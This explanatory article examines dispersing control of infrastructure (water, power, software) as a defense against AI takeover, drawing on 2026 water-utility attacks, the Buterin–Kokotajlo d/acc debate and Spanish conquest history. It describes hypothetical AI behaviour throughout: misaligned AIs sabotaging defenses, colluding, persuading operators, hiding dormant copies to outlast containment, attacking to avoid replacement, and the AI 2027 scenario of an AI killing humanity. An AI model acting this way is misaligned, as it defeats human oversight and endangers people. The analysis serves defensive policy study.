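# Decentralizing infrastructure as a defense against AI takeover

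## What dispersing control means and which takeovers it is meant to stop

Some proposals in AI safety and technology policy would decentralize infrastructure to defend against AI takeover. Many independent parties would run electricity, water, software, payments and other essentials, so that an AI system acting against human wishes could not take them over through a few control points. The idea borrows from the older engineering practice of keeping spare equipment and manual controls in case the main system fails.

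Water supply offers a small-scale contrast. *Cloud SCADA solves big problems for small utilities* (Mundie, 2022) describes a utility whose cloud-based control system runs remote booster pumps automatically and keeps the tanks at levels that the staff choose. (SCADA, short for supervisory control and data acquisition, is software for monitoring and controlling industrial equipment.) In Braham, Minnesota, a city of about 1,700 people, a cyberattack shut down the controls of the well and the treatment plant in July 2026. *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that workers took manual control of the pump and restored the flow in a couple of hours. ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls* gives the time as 90 minutes and adds that the crew restored a backup of the affected system. Meanwhile, residents drew on the water tower, which usually holds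 enough for two days. A utility that relies on a distant service can recover this way only if it also keeps some means of running the pumps on site.

### Takeover, rogue AI and loss of control

An AI takeover happens when AI systems gain decisive power over people that people cannot take back. A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside the control of its developers and users. Either can happen without the other. For example, a rogue AI that copies itself to a rented server and does nothing more has not carried out a takeover. People could also lose power to AI systems that never disobeyed anyone.

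Policy documents more often use the term "loss of control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, applies it to scenarios in which nobody controls one or more general-purpose AI systems any longer and regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". A takeover lies at the "impossible" end of that range. Experts disagree widely about how likely such scenarios are. Some think human extinction is plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time.

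The same work lists three conditions for loss of control: the AI has sufficient capabilities, it tends to use them harmfully, and people have deployed it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. Dispersal affects only the opportunity, by limiting how much an AI can control from any one position.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, starts from the same definition and argues that security engineering can move some scenarios from "impossible" to "extremely costly". Defenders would rely on physical and mathematical limits that a superintelligent system cannot get around, such as a power plant shutdown switch that only a person on site can operate, so they would not have to outwit the system. Dispersing control has the similarly modest aim of leaving people able to recover control.

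### Location, ownership and command

Dispersing control means arranging a system so that many independent parties each run a part of it and no single party can command the whole. Putting equipment in many places helps against floods and bombs, and giving it many legal owners helps against one firm's bankruptcy or bad judgment, but neither is enough to disperse control. That also depends on who can give orders that the equipment will obey.

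A hundred towns could each own their waterworks but all hire the same contractor, whose administrator account can change the pump settings in every town. Whoever holds that account can control all hundred systems as one, even though they have separate sites and owners. Conversely, a single company could own a hundred plants but let only the local manager control each one, with no override at headquarters.

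It is also harder to see who commands a system than where it is or who owns it. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber security agency, advises operators in a guide to cutting vital industrial systems off from other networks. They should look for dependencies on vendors' remote access, cloud services (including "private" clouds), shared login systems and the time signals that keep computers' clocks in step. The agency distinguishes physical separation, in which vital systems share no active equipment with others, from isolation, the ability to disconnect and keep working. A practical test of dispersed command is therefore to disconnect a site and see whether it still runs. The agency recommends testing all vital systems, because testing only a few may miss some dependencies. SecurityWeek describes the goal of such guidance as delivering essential services in isolation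 for weeks or months.

Some owners do not know what connections they have. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) warned water utilities that operators, vendors or contractors may have installed undocumented cellular modems that routine security scans miss.

### Spares, single points of failure and shared flaws

Engineers have terms for the ways in which spreading things out succeeds or fails. A single point of failure is one component whose loss brings down the whole system or whose capture hands over control of it. Redundancy is spare capacity that can take over when a component fails. Diversity means building the spares differently so that one flaw does not affect them all. A wood stove, for example, is a better backup for an electric heater than a second electric heater, because it still works in a power cut. A shared flaw is a defect common to many nominally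 separate systems. If every apartment in a block has the same model of lock, one trick can open them all. When a shared flaw makes systems fail together, engineers call it a common-mode failure.

Braham's water tower gave the city both redundancy and diversity, since water runs down from a tower whether or not the pump controller works. The attack exploited a flaw that many water systems shared. The United States has more than 150,000 water and wastewater systems, so the sector is already highly dispersed in location and largely dispersed in ownership. Yet within days attackers hit over 30 systems in Minnesota and nine in Michigan, according to *Amid fears of Iranian cyberattacks, Michigan joins Minnesota* (Casey, 2026). The FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) traced incidents in at least seven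 states to two models from one manufacturer's line of controllers, the small industrial computers that run pumps and valves. Outside contractors had also set up several victims' networks in similar ways, which may have let the attackers reuse what worked on one customer against the next.

SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) gives the later federal count of more than 100 internet-exposed systems targeted in a month. That is under a tenth of one percent of the sector, so dispersal did not fail outright, but we can infer little from the count about how many other utilities had the same weakness and were not attacked. Iranian hackers were suspected, and the episode is evidence about infrastructure rather than about how an AI would behave.

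### Capture, disablement and footholds

A hostile AI might want to capture infrastructure, disable it, or gain a foothold in it. Capture means taking control of a system in order to use it, for example to direct electricity to particular data centers. Disablement means stopping a system from working, which doesn't require controlling it. A foothold is any machine or account where a rogue AI can keep running or keep a copy of itself.

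Whether an AI would try to capture infrastructure or break it depends on its situation. Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI would need to operate worldwide: data centers, networks, autonomous robots, production facilities and power. An AI that still depends on people to maintain these has a reason to capture them intact, while one that only needs to keep people from interfering for a while might settle for breaking things.

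The July attackers mostly disabled systems. They changed passwords and network addresses, which left operators unable to monitor or control their equipment. This did not require knowing how to run a waterworks. The FBI and EPA report flooding and loss of water pressure. At least one organization also found altered control programs at several sites, which comes closer to capture. The damage depended partly on whether a utility could switch to manual operation. Plymouth, a Minnesota city of about 80,000, found compromised controllers at two water towers and 14 sewer pumping stations, disconnected them from the cellular network and ran everything by hand until it had dealt with the breach.

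An invented example shows why dispersal affects the three aims so differently. Suppose an attacker has a 10 percent chance of breaking into any one control system. If a single center runs the water for 20 towns, the attacker has a 10 percent chance of capturing everything. If each town runs its own system and each break-in succeeds or fails independently, the chance of capturing all 20 is 0.1²⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion. But the chance of gaining a foothold in at least one system rises to about 88 percent (1 − 0.9²⁰).

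Whether dispersal protects against disablement depends on how the systems are connected. If the towns can supply one another and any ten systems are enough for everyone, the attacker must disable at least 11, and the chance of that is below one in a million. If the water has to pass through all 20 systems in sequence, disabling any one of them stops the supply, so dispersal raises the attacker's chance of success from 10 percent to 88 percent.

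If all 20 towns share a flaw, such as a default password, that the attacker has a 1 percent chance of discovering, the chance of losing them all at once goes back up to about 1 percent. Adding another hundred towns with the same password would not lower it. The example also overstates the benefit of dispersal by assuming that every town is defended as well as the central operator. Casey notes that local water plants often lack the money and know-how to install security updates.

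Measures that protect against capture can also make an intruder's foothold harder to find. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that isolated systems may miss security updates and become less visible from outside. Gruetzemacher worries that a rogue AI might leave dormant copies of itself on many scattered devices and restart once the emergency measures end.

Those emergency measures, called containment, stop a rogue AI from operating or spreading. They can include shutting data centers or cutting networks and power, which means people would be disabling their own infrastructure. Gruetzemacher argues that officials are more likely to order a shutdown if they expect the harm to be manageable. Switching off the internet does less harm to a town that can pump water without it. So the same dispersal could give a rogue AI more places to hide but also leave people freer to act against it.

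### Four proposals

The broadest of the main proposals is defensive and decentralized acceleration, or d/acc, from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. He wants to speed up technologies that favor defense and do not give more power to a central authority. The program covers biological and digital defenses as well as physical infrastructure.

Local-first software keeps the main copy of the data on the user's own device and works without a server. Users can still synchronize with one another when they have a connection. If the company behind the software disappears, or someone hijacks its servers, users still have their files and can keep working.

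Distributed energy replaces or supplements large power stations with many small generators and batteries near where the power is used, such as rooftop solar panels or a town's gas engine. With the right equipment, part of the grid can run on its own when it is cut off from the rest, which engineers call islanding.

The fourth proposal is for legislators to require hospitals, banks, utilities and other providers of essential services to keep backups and to show that they can work without their usual suppliers. The reasoning is that a firm pays for its own backup while much of the benefit goes to others.

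### The evidence on societal resilience

AI policy researchers discuss measures like these under the heading of societal resilience, which Bengio and colleagues define as a society's capacity to withstand shocks and harms, keep its vital functions running, recover, and adapt so that the next shock does less damage. In July 2026, the *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities, made resilience a fourth pillar of AI safety research alongside risk assessment, safe development and control, on the grounds that growing misuse and malfunction had shown prevention alone to be insufficient.

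The *International AI Safety Report 2026* nonetheless finds current resilience efforts "uneven and largely untested". Procedures for responding to cyberattacks are fairly mature, but for most measures there is little concrete evidence that they work against harms from AI. The report lists some measures that come close to dispersal, such as offline backups and dividing networks into segments, but their track record comes from dealing with other threats. Funding is also uneven. The UK AI Security Institute's grants for safeguarding societal systems total up to £4 million, while private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but AI resilience is only one of the causes the pledge covers.

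A society's resilience to AI risks is hard to measure. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, proposed indicators of a society's vulnerability to these risks and its capacity to cope with a shock and adapt over the longer term. When they tried the method on Australia, they found several gaps, including in medical stockpiles. They could not say whether the country was resilient enough, because nobody has defined "enough" and there were no scores from other countries for comparison.

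### Takeovers that dispersal hardly touches

Dispersal is a defense against an AI that has to seize control. But governments could also hand control over voluntarily. One might give AI systems authority over its budget, courts and army because they do the work better and more cheaply, and others might follow so as not to fall behind. Dispersal would not slow this process much, because a thousand independent town councils could make the same choice one after another.

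Bengio and colleagues call this passive loss of control, in which over-reliance on AI undermines human authority. Their chapter on loss of control sets it aside to focus on the active kind. Gruetzemacher counts it as "accidental" loss of control and includes cases in which people lose survival skills or cannot agree to switch the systems off. Dispersal helps somewhat with the skills, since a crew that regularly runs its pumps by hand will remember how, but it does very little to help people agree on a shutdown.

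An AI could also get around dispersed control by persuading operators to follow its instructions, in which case it would need no password. Persuading many operators takes more effort than deceiving one chief engineer, but perhaps not much more for a system that can hold thousands of conversations at once.

Finally, operators may install the AI in their systems themselves. McLaughlin reports on a project, funded by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, to train AI agents that would defend water systems from attackers in real time. This could help small utilities that have no security staff. But if thousands of them came to rely on copies of the same agent, with permission to operate the controls, they would all share any fault in that agent's goals, even if each town owned its own water system.

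## The case for dispersal and the objections to it

Vitalik Buterin has made the fullest argument for dispersal as a defense against AI in a series of essays that began in November 2023. Several AI researchers have responded publicly. Neither side has experimental evidence, so the dispute depends largely on predictions about how fast AI will improve and who will control the best systems.

### What d/acc asks for

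Buterin (2023), in *My techno-optimism*, complained that too many plans for averting disaster give a small group extreme and secret power in the hope that the group will use it wisely. He proposed choosing technologies by whether they help attackers or defenders, an approach he called d/acc. The "d" stands for several words. "Defense" covers inventions that protect people more than they help anyone attack. "Differential" means developing those inventions ahead of others, an idea with roots in the effective altruism movement. "Decentralization" and "democracy" exclude protection that works only if everyone hands power to a central authority.

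Buterin thinks these aims support one another. Switzerland leaves much of its government to the cantons, and he attributes its survival partly to mountains that make invasion difficult. He sees the opposite on the open Eurasian steppe, where attack was easy. These examples are hand-picked, and good defenses can also concentrate power, since a castle protects whoever owns it. Buterin (2025) acknowledges this in *d/acc* and wants Swiss-style defense rather than the kind feudal lords had.

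In the 2023 essay he called resilient infrastructure the most underrated form of physical defense. He expected most deaths in a nuclear war to come from broken supply chains rather than from blast and radiation. Equipment that lets people live without long supply chains would help them survive and be of little use to an attacker. He also warned that when software routes everything through a few central points, the operators of those points can spy on people or shut them out.

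In his 2025 essay, Buterin describes what he thinks goes wrong when someone drops part of the program. Developers who spread technology widely but neglect defense may prevent any one group from becoming a dictatorship, but they leave everybody open to attack, and frightened people may accept a protector who never gives up power. If developers build defenses but neglect decentralization, central authorities can themselves become the danger. He cites Covid, when major governments had funded research that may have started the pandemic and the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. Societies that disperse their defenses but try to halt technological progress lose its benefits, and anyone who violates the halt gets ahead. Buterin grants that limits on nuclear weapons have worked so far, but he doubts that such restraint can last forever.

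### Who would pay, and the liability proposal

Buterin argued in his 2023 essay that the pursuit of profit would not lead to the right technologies, but Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, pointed out that Buterin did not say what changes to the market would. Safety is often a public good, meaning that people benefit from it whether or not they pay, so markets supply too little of it.

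By 2025 Buterin had acknowledged that d/acc makes funding harder, because many businesses depend on the central points of control that he wants to remove. One of his answers is a grant system called deep funding. Human jurors answer a random sample of narrow questions, such as whether project A or project B contributed more to project C. Anyone can submit an AI model that answers all the questions, and the final scores come from the mix of models that best matches the jurors' answers. This system suits open-source software, where projects build on one another, better than it suits physical infrastructure such as a town's spare pump.

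His other answer is liability. Debates about who should pay for damage done by AI usually concern its users, the companies that offer it as a service, and its developers. Buterin would also hold liable the owners or operators of any equipment that an AI takes over, for example by hacking, while doing something catastrophic. If an AI hijacked a chemical plant's controls and released a toxic gas, the plant's owner could owe damages, which gives the owner a reason to secure the controls beforehand. Buterin likes liability because it does not depend on predicting what dangerous AI will look like. California's unsuccessful bill SB-1047, by contrast, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and the Chinese company DeepSeek soon trained a leading model for about $6 million.

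Liability is poorly suited to preventing takeover, though, because nobody can collect damages after a successful one. The threat of a lawsuit helps only by pushing people to fix weaknesses that smaller disasters would also exploit. A city the size of Braham could not pay for a catastrophe anyway. It might hire a large security contractor to protect itself, but if thousands of cities hired the same one, the law would have concentrated command instead of dispersing it. Buterin concedes that liability does not reach militaries, which he considers the most likely source of an AI catastrophe. He calls both liability and a separate plan for pausing industrial AI hardware stopgaps.

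### Defenders with AI of their own

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which companies build superhuman AI by 2027. In the darker of its two endings, an AI called Consensus-1 quietly infects people in major cities with engineered diseases in 2030, triggers the diseases with a chemical spray and sends drones to kill the survivors.

Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, accepts much of the scenario for the sake of argument but objects that only one side benefits from its technological progress. People in the scenario can expect cures for cancer and aging by 2029, yet their defenses stay roughly as they are now. He reasons that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest can fit buildings with sensors, air filters and germ-killing lamps.

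He roughly estimates that cleaner air might cut disease transmission by a factor of 4, immediate alerts to infected people by 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by 1.5. Together these would cut transmission by a factor of 18, so a patient who would have infected 15 others would infect fewer than one on average, and the disease would die out. The figures are guesses, and multiplying them assumes that nearly everyone adopts all three measures and that none makes another redundant.

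Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, mainly objects that misaligned AIs, meaning AIs that pursue goals their makers did not intend, would build the defenses. He expects that by 2028 the leading AI companies would have bought, partnered with or crushed their competitors. Nearly all the systems developing new technology would then be misaligned, and they would sabotage any defense that stood in their way. Abram Demski, an AI researcher who joined the discussion, added that the AIs could fail to produce a crucial defense or produce a poor version.

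Tom Davidson, another AI researcher, replied that this kind of sabotage risks discovery. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defenses and have human experts write their own list. If the experts found an excellent idea that the AI missed, the company would have some evidence of misalignment and could train against it. Kokotajlo answered that an AI could fund plenty of impressive projects and leave out only the ones that mattered, and that employees would never agree on whether the omission was sinister. When Lukas Finnveden, also an AI researcher, suggested that a company united behind d/acc could have a substantial effect, Kokotajlo conceded that this would be different, since he had imagined leaders who already trusted their AI. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether the people in charge would be suspicious enough to check.

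### Local control, hacking and persuasion

Buterin sets conditions of his own. Local authorities must run physical security, and Consensus-1 must not control all of those authorities. Consensus-1 must also be unable to hack every country's or city's defenses at once, and it must not dominate public information so completely that nobody wants to do the work of defense.

Buterin thinks security could come under more local control or less. Police forces are national in some countries and local in others. As governments rebuild their security for the AI era, they could all come to depend on one contractor, such as Palantir, or they could combine local and open-source technology.

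Kokotajlo agrees that such measures might prevent a sudden, total defeat but denies that they would stop the AI from winning a war. Even if France's power grid could resist a superintelligent hacker, France would still have to defeat an army of robots and drones built with the industrial capacity of the United States and China. Finnveden suggests that a government could buy AI from several companies for different parts of its military, so that no single system would command all of it. Kokotajlo thinks this is possible but unlikely, because it would slow the United States in its race with China and because American leaders in the scenario already believe that their AI is safe.

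His point about France is strongest once the AI has its own army. An AI that is still building one needs electricity and factories, and denying it those could delay it. But in *AI 2027* the leaders give the AI what it needs because they trust it, and dispersal offers little protection against that.

Buterin admits that he is more optimistic about defending against hacking than most security experts. He expects AI to help defenders as well as attackers find bugs, and eventually to let developers remove every bug from critical programs before release. Part of his evidence is a trend in bugs per thousand lines of code, from a survey he had an AI compile. He adds that if millions of superintelligent AIs could not write secure code, we should doubt that superintelligence is as powerful as the scenario supposes.

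Even if he is right about new software, better code does not protect old equipment, such as a pump controller of the kind attacked in July 2026, until somebody installs that code and sets it up properly.

To counter persuasion, Buterin wants a less uniform information system and personal AI that runs on people's own devices and is loyal to them. An early example is Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's phone. Universal adoption would take a long time, so he would settle for giving good tools to politicians, civil servants and some corporate staff. Kokotajlo doubts that such tools would exist in time. In the scenario's darker ending, nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone until it is too late, and American leaders would be unlikely to trust an adviser built by the Chinese rival.

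Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long advocated stopping the development of superintelligence, made a more general objection without having read the essay. He asked where, if defensive AI tends to stay ahead of harmful AI, the AI is that talks people out of AI-induced psychosis, and why nobody built it beforehand. He also said that even after Covid, governments had not shut down research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone invested heavily in defenses.

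Buterin's own work provides a small counterexample. Ethereum's participants run several different programs, called clients, to keep the network going, and a fault in a client that most of them used could affect the whole system. According to Buterin's 2023 essay, deliberate effort cut the most popular client's share from above 70 percent to under 45 percent. But this was a technically minded community that already valued decentralization, and changing programs is much cheaper than rebuilding a water system. *Planning and Preparedness*, from the research organization RAND, reports a common finding across RAND's work on advanced AI that people must develop the tools for a crisis long before it arrives.

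### Armoring the sheep

Buterin sums up his preference as more "armor the sheep" and less "hunt down all the wolves". Hunting down every attacker would require a dominant power with surveillance everywhere, and a powerful AI could take over that surveillance system and use it against people. Air filters and manual controls are much harder to misuse in this way.

This was possibly the only one of Buterin's policy conclusions that Kokotajlo rejected. Kokotajlo would also rather armor the sheep where possible, but he argues that societies deal with murder by catching murderers because they cannot put everyone in body armor. He puts superintelligence in the same category. In his view, weaker AIs might safely be misaligned, but the most powerful ones must not be. Buterin also wrote in 2023 that nobody wants a world where everyone must wear literal body armor, so the two disagree less about the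 principle than about whether armor could work against superintelligence.

Buterin argues that a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that already holds a powerful position. He does not claim that armor would bring people a clean victory. Suppose such an AI values its present position at 60 and total control at 100, and would lose everything if its attack failed. It would gain by attacking only if its chance of success were above 60 percent, so defenses that lowered the chance to 50 percent would be enough to deter it. However, if the AI expected its developers to replace it next week, its position would be worth almost nothing, and it would gain by attacking at almost any odds. Deterrence also leaves the AI in place, where it can wait for better odds.

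### Whether rival AIs would check one another

In 2023, Buterin was skeptical of relying on many AIs to keep one another in balance when no single AI can be trusted. He expected the strongest AI to pull ahead quickly by improving itself, and he had learned from Ethereum that balance takes constant effort. He also thought that no group of people working with ordinary tools could match a superintelligence, and proposed linking human brains more closely to computers. His 2025 reply to *AI 2027* relies much more on capable AIs that work for the defenders.

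Demski doubts that more companies would mean much more variety among AIs. Even hundreds of companies would train their AIs with similar methods on similar data, so the systems might behave alike. If each of five companies independently had a 20 percent chance of building a trustworthy AI, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 67 percent, but it would stay at 20 percent if they all shared a flaw or all avoided it.

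Finnveden worries that AIs with different goals could still cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Davidson asked why they would not make deals with people instead. One AI could inform on the others in return for a reward. People can back their promises with courts and contracts, while an AI plotting to break the law has few ways to show its accomplices that they can trust it.

Finnveden supports offering such deals but doubts that they would reliably prevent a takeover. He thinks people are unlikely to offer AIs a large share of future resources, and that once AIs are capable enough, people could not tell which ones were telling the truth. Davidson accepts that superintelligent AIs would eventually become good at making deals while people might not, but he maintains that a few people could make a credible offer to an AI that wanted only modest resources. Thane Ruthenis, another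 participant, thinks any deal would be worthless because people could not enforce it against a superintelligence.

### Buterin's position in 2026

In March 2026 Buterin introduced the term "sanctuary technologies" for free, open-source tools that help people live, work and cooperate despite outside pressure. Blockchain Commons' *Sanctuary Exodus* quotes his aim of "preventing the winner from having total victory" in struggles over technology. According to Bankless (2026), he also used the announcement to call for "interdependence that cannot be weaponized", which addresses his earlier worry about central points of control. *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) discusses the idea together with the danger of relying too much on automated systems.

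His examples include the messaging app Signal, AI models that run on a user's own computer, and Starlink, the satellite internet service. Starlink can replace damaged cables in a war zone, but one corporation owns and controls it, however many people use it. Christopher Allen, who wrote the Blockchain Commons article, objects that this corporation could change whom it serves. He prefers the test that the Ethereum Foundation, which supports Ethereum's development, adopted that month: whether Ethereum could keep working if the foundation disappeared.

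Late in 2026 Buterin applied similar reasoning to AI companies in response to "Plan C", a strategy under which safety-minded laboratories would gain a lead over less trusted rivals and then push for a worldwide halt. In EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), Elias Mercer reports that Buterin argued the plan could make the laboratories distrust one another. Buterin called for wider defensive capacity, for splitting up model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI) and for broader access to open-weight models, which anyone can download. He also called for cryptographic checks and international oversight, according to a second report by Mercer, EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026).

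Open-weight models would give defenders AI that no company could withdraw, and Kokotajlo agreed in 2025 that outright hostility to such models had become riskier. But attackers can download them too. Yonathan Arbel pointed out in the same discussion that users already remove the safeguards from many open models, and that a future breakthrough might let a powerful model run on modest equipment. Buterin's case for openness therefore depends on defenders gaining more from these models than attackers do.

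### Safeguards based on physical and mathematical limits

Some defenses would not need a friendly AI. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, RAND researchers Vermeer and Heitzenrater hypothesize that engineers can build reliable safeguards on limits that even a superintelligence cannot overcome. They look for such limits in computation, information theory and the difficulty of manipulating physical objects. They aim to make attacks harder to carry out and more likely to be detected, which would give people time to respond.

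In one example, Alice and Bob exchange a message while an AI called AIvan tries to read it. When AIvan learns to find stored keys, Alice and Bob take the keys offline. They then shield their equipment against stray radio signals and adopt encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Finally, they use a one-time pad, a random key as long as the message, which they use once and then destroy. Without the key, every possible message of that length is equally likely, so AIvan's intelligence doesn't help it decipher the message. AIvan can still try to steal the key or talk someone into revealing it.

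Other kinds of encryption offer less certainty than the one-time pad because they depend on mathematical problems that nobody yet knows how to solve quickly. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #197* that in December 2026 the US government and eight large technology companies urged a rapid move to quantum-resistant encryption after new advances in cryptography. Defenders may have to replace their encryption at short notice, which is hard to do across thousands of small utilities.

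To make it harder for an AI to persuade people to act on its behalf, Vermeer and Heitzenrater suggest requiring several people to approve an action. If an AI has a 30 percent chance of persuading each of five operators and all five must agree, it succeeds about 0.2 percent of the time. Otherwise, at least one person has refused and can raise the alarm. But if the AI wants to prevent an action, such as an emergency shutdown, it needs to persuade only one of the five, and has an 83 percent chance of doing so. Letting any three of the five decide makes both chances about 16 percent. These figures assume that the operators decide independently, so persuading one does not make the others more likely to give in.

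In *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objects that human attackers have already defeated many of the proposed safeguards. The Stuxnet malware, for example, crossed an air gap, the physical separation between a computer and outside networks. Such barriers can therefore fail in practice, but this does not refute the claim about fundamental limits, because an air gap that lets people carry data across is not a complete barrier.

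The critic also finds the approach slow and narrow. Engineers would have to evaluate and re-evaluate every safeguard, which could take years, and few decision-makers yet see a reason to start. An AI might frighten people into submission by killing one percent of the population with weapons, poisoned food or hacked cars. Securing weapons, food supplies and cars is a far larger task than protecting a secret message, and a superintelligence might also invent weapons that nobody had prepared for.

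Even so, the critic thinks the work is worth pursuing, because defenses at the point of attack would help against anyone's AI, including one that a hostile state or careless user had modified. The critic also recommends reducing how many people can access vital infrastructure controls. That conflicts with dispersal if it leaves a few people in command of everything, but the two are compatible if each town has its own small group of operators who cannot control any other town's equipment.

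### How much time and how many rivals the argument needs

Buterin expects superhuman AI later than 2027 and says his arguments grow stronger the longer it takes. Kokotajlo agrees. They also differ over how far ahead the leading AI would be. Kokotajlo fears that a misaligned AI with a six-month lead over the best trustworthy one would win. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he expects that making an AI trustworthy would set a company back by more than that. Davidson replied that both an AI takeover and the rollout of physical defenses would take years, so a six-month delay would be tolerable.

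Whether the hostile AI's lead is tolerable depends on how long the lead is, how long the AI needs to prepare a takeover, and how long people need to install their defenses. Suppose the hostile AI needs 36 months and people with a trustworthy AI need 24. If the trustworthy AI arrives six months late, the defenses are ready after 30 months, six months before the attacker is. If better robots make both sides ten times faster, the attacker needs 3.6 months and the defenders need 2.4. But the defenders still start six months late, so they finish after 8.4 months, which is too late. Buterin's expectation that AI will speed up construction therefore weakens Davidson's reply, unless the lead shrinks too or people start building before the trustworthy AI arrives.

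The premise looks better in late 2026 than it did in the scenario, at least on the number of rivals. Mowshowitz (2026) finds in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one combined measure of ability and three points behind on another. No single company has the decisive lead that would leave everyone else defenseless. But Buterin's argument requires at least one capable AI that people can trust and that will not join the other AIs against them, and two systems with equal scores could both fail to meet that requirement.

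The premise that there is enough time looks weaker. Mowshowitz thinks that AIs capable of overthrowing governments might arrive within a year if trends continue. A year is too short for most of the rollout Davidson has in mind, and Buterin's more ambitious defenses do not exist yet. In a year, a utility could still install hand-operated valves and spare pumps and train its staff to run them.

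## What the Spanish conquests suggest about central control

The Spanish conquests offer some evidence on whether central control makes a society easier for an outnumbered attacker to take over. In the sixteenth century, small Spanish expeditions attacked peoples across the Americas. Some of these peoples lived under emperors with tax collectors and labor drafts, while others recognized little authority above the village or band. The empires lost their capitals within a few years, while several of the less centralized peoples held out for generations.

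### Two empires and three long wars

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) reports that Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men and 13 horses. The Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, which had over 200,000 inhabitants, fell in August 1521. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, seized the emperor Atahualpa at their first meeting, and took the capital, Cuzco, the next year.

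The Mapuche of southern Chile were much harder to conquer. The Spanish founded forts and towns in their country from 1550 onward. In December 1598, about 600 Mapuche warriors ambushed the governor of Chile and his force of 50 Spaniards and 300 native auxiliaries at Curalaba, killing nearly all of them. A general uprising then destroyed seven Spanish towns. Spain accepted a frontier, and its governors met Mapuche leaders in regular parliaments until late in the eighteenth century.

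The Spanish fought the nomadic Chichimeca peoples of northern Mexico for forty years from 1550, then turned to assimilating them, according to Lumen Learning's *Indigenous Efforts Against Colonialism*. *Conquests*, a chapter on the Maya, describes the invasions of the many small Maya states as protracted and incomplete. The last independent Maya kingdom, the Itza kingdom, fell in 1697, 176 years after Tenochtitlan fell.

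The contrast between the Inca and the Chichimeca looks larger or smaller depending on what counts as conquest. An Inca remnant resisted until 1572, so Spain took forty years to finish conquering Peru, about as long as it fought the Chichimeca. But the Spanish held the capital and collected the revenue in Peru for most of that time.

### Ruling through a captive and his officials

*Resilient Cultures* (Washington State Magazine, 2003) argues that the Aztecs and Incas were more vulnerable because they had built dense, complex societies. Colonial governors replaced the old rulers and otherwise relied on existing institutions.

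A captured emperor was useful because his subjects were used to obeying him. Kokotajlo describes Cortés holding the emperor Moctezuma hostage and ruling Tenochtitlan through him. After Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa, Atahualpa's army held back, probably in part to protect his life. Pizarro issued orders through him for months before killing him. This control was fragile. Tenochtitlan rose against the Spanish in 1520 and drove them out with heavy losses. Manco Inca, Pizarro's later puppet ruler, escaped and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, although he failed to retake Cuzco. The story of Moctezuma's obedience may also be unreliable, since much of it comes from Cortés, who had to justify his illegal expedition to the king.

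In Chile, capturing a leader achieved less. The Spanish captured the war chief Michimalonco in 1541 and freed him in exchange for his gold mines and some of his people to work them. His brother Trangolonco soon revolted, destroyed the mining settlement and called on the chiefs of three valleys for warriors. That September, Michimalonco attacked the new town of Santiago and left it in ruins.

Spain could also take over existing systems for collecting taxes and labor. Garfias and Sellars's *From Conquest to Centralization* describes how it did so through the encomienda, a grant that let a colonist take tribute and labor from a local population in return for defending it and promoting Christianity. Communities in central Mexico were already organized to pay the Aztec Empire, so the new system needed very few royal officials. The Mapuche, by contrast, had no equivalent of the Inca labor draft,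 and most refused to work for the Spanish.

Where there was no such system, the colonists had to deal with smaller groups. In Paraguay, Guaraní men worked only when the senior women of their families told them to, so settlers brought Guaraní women into their own households to gain access to workers, according to Washington State Magazine. Elsewhere, colonists pressed peoples who governed by consensus to appoint leaders who could sign binding treaties. Constant war also led many communities to replace their temporary chiefs with permanent ones. An attack can therefore make a dispersed society more centralized.

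Even in Mexico, taking the capital did not give the Spanish Crown direct command of the country. Garfias and Sellars find that the Crown depended on encomienda holders, who had their own militias, to put down revolts, and that these holders kept much of the revenue. The Crown replaced them with salaried officials sooner in districts where the population fell faster, because there was less danger of rebellion and less tribute for the holders to defend.

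To test whether population loss caused the change, Garfias and Sellars used tree rings to identify droughts followed by wet years. This weather caused outbreaks of a deadly disease but probably had little other effect on how the Crown governed. The link between population loss and the change held up in this test. In Yucatán, where the native population stayed relatively dense, the encomienda lasted well into the eighteenth century. The threat of local resistance thus limited central power long after the emperor was gone.

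### Disease, terrain and wealth

The peoples who were conquered quickly differed from those who were not in several ways besides central control. Epidemics are an obvious rival explanation. The native population of central Mexico fell by up to 90 percent in the first century of Spanish rule, and disease spread most easily where people lived close together, as they did in the empires.

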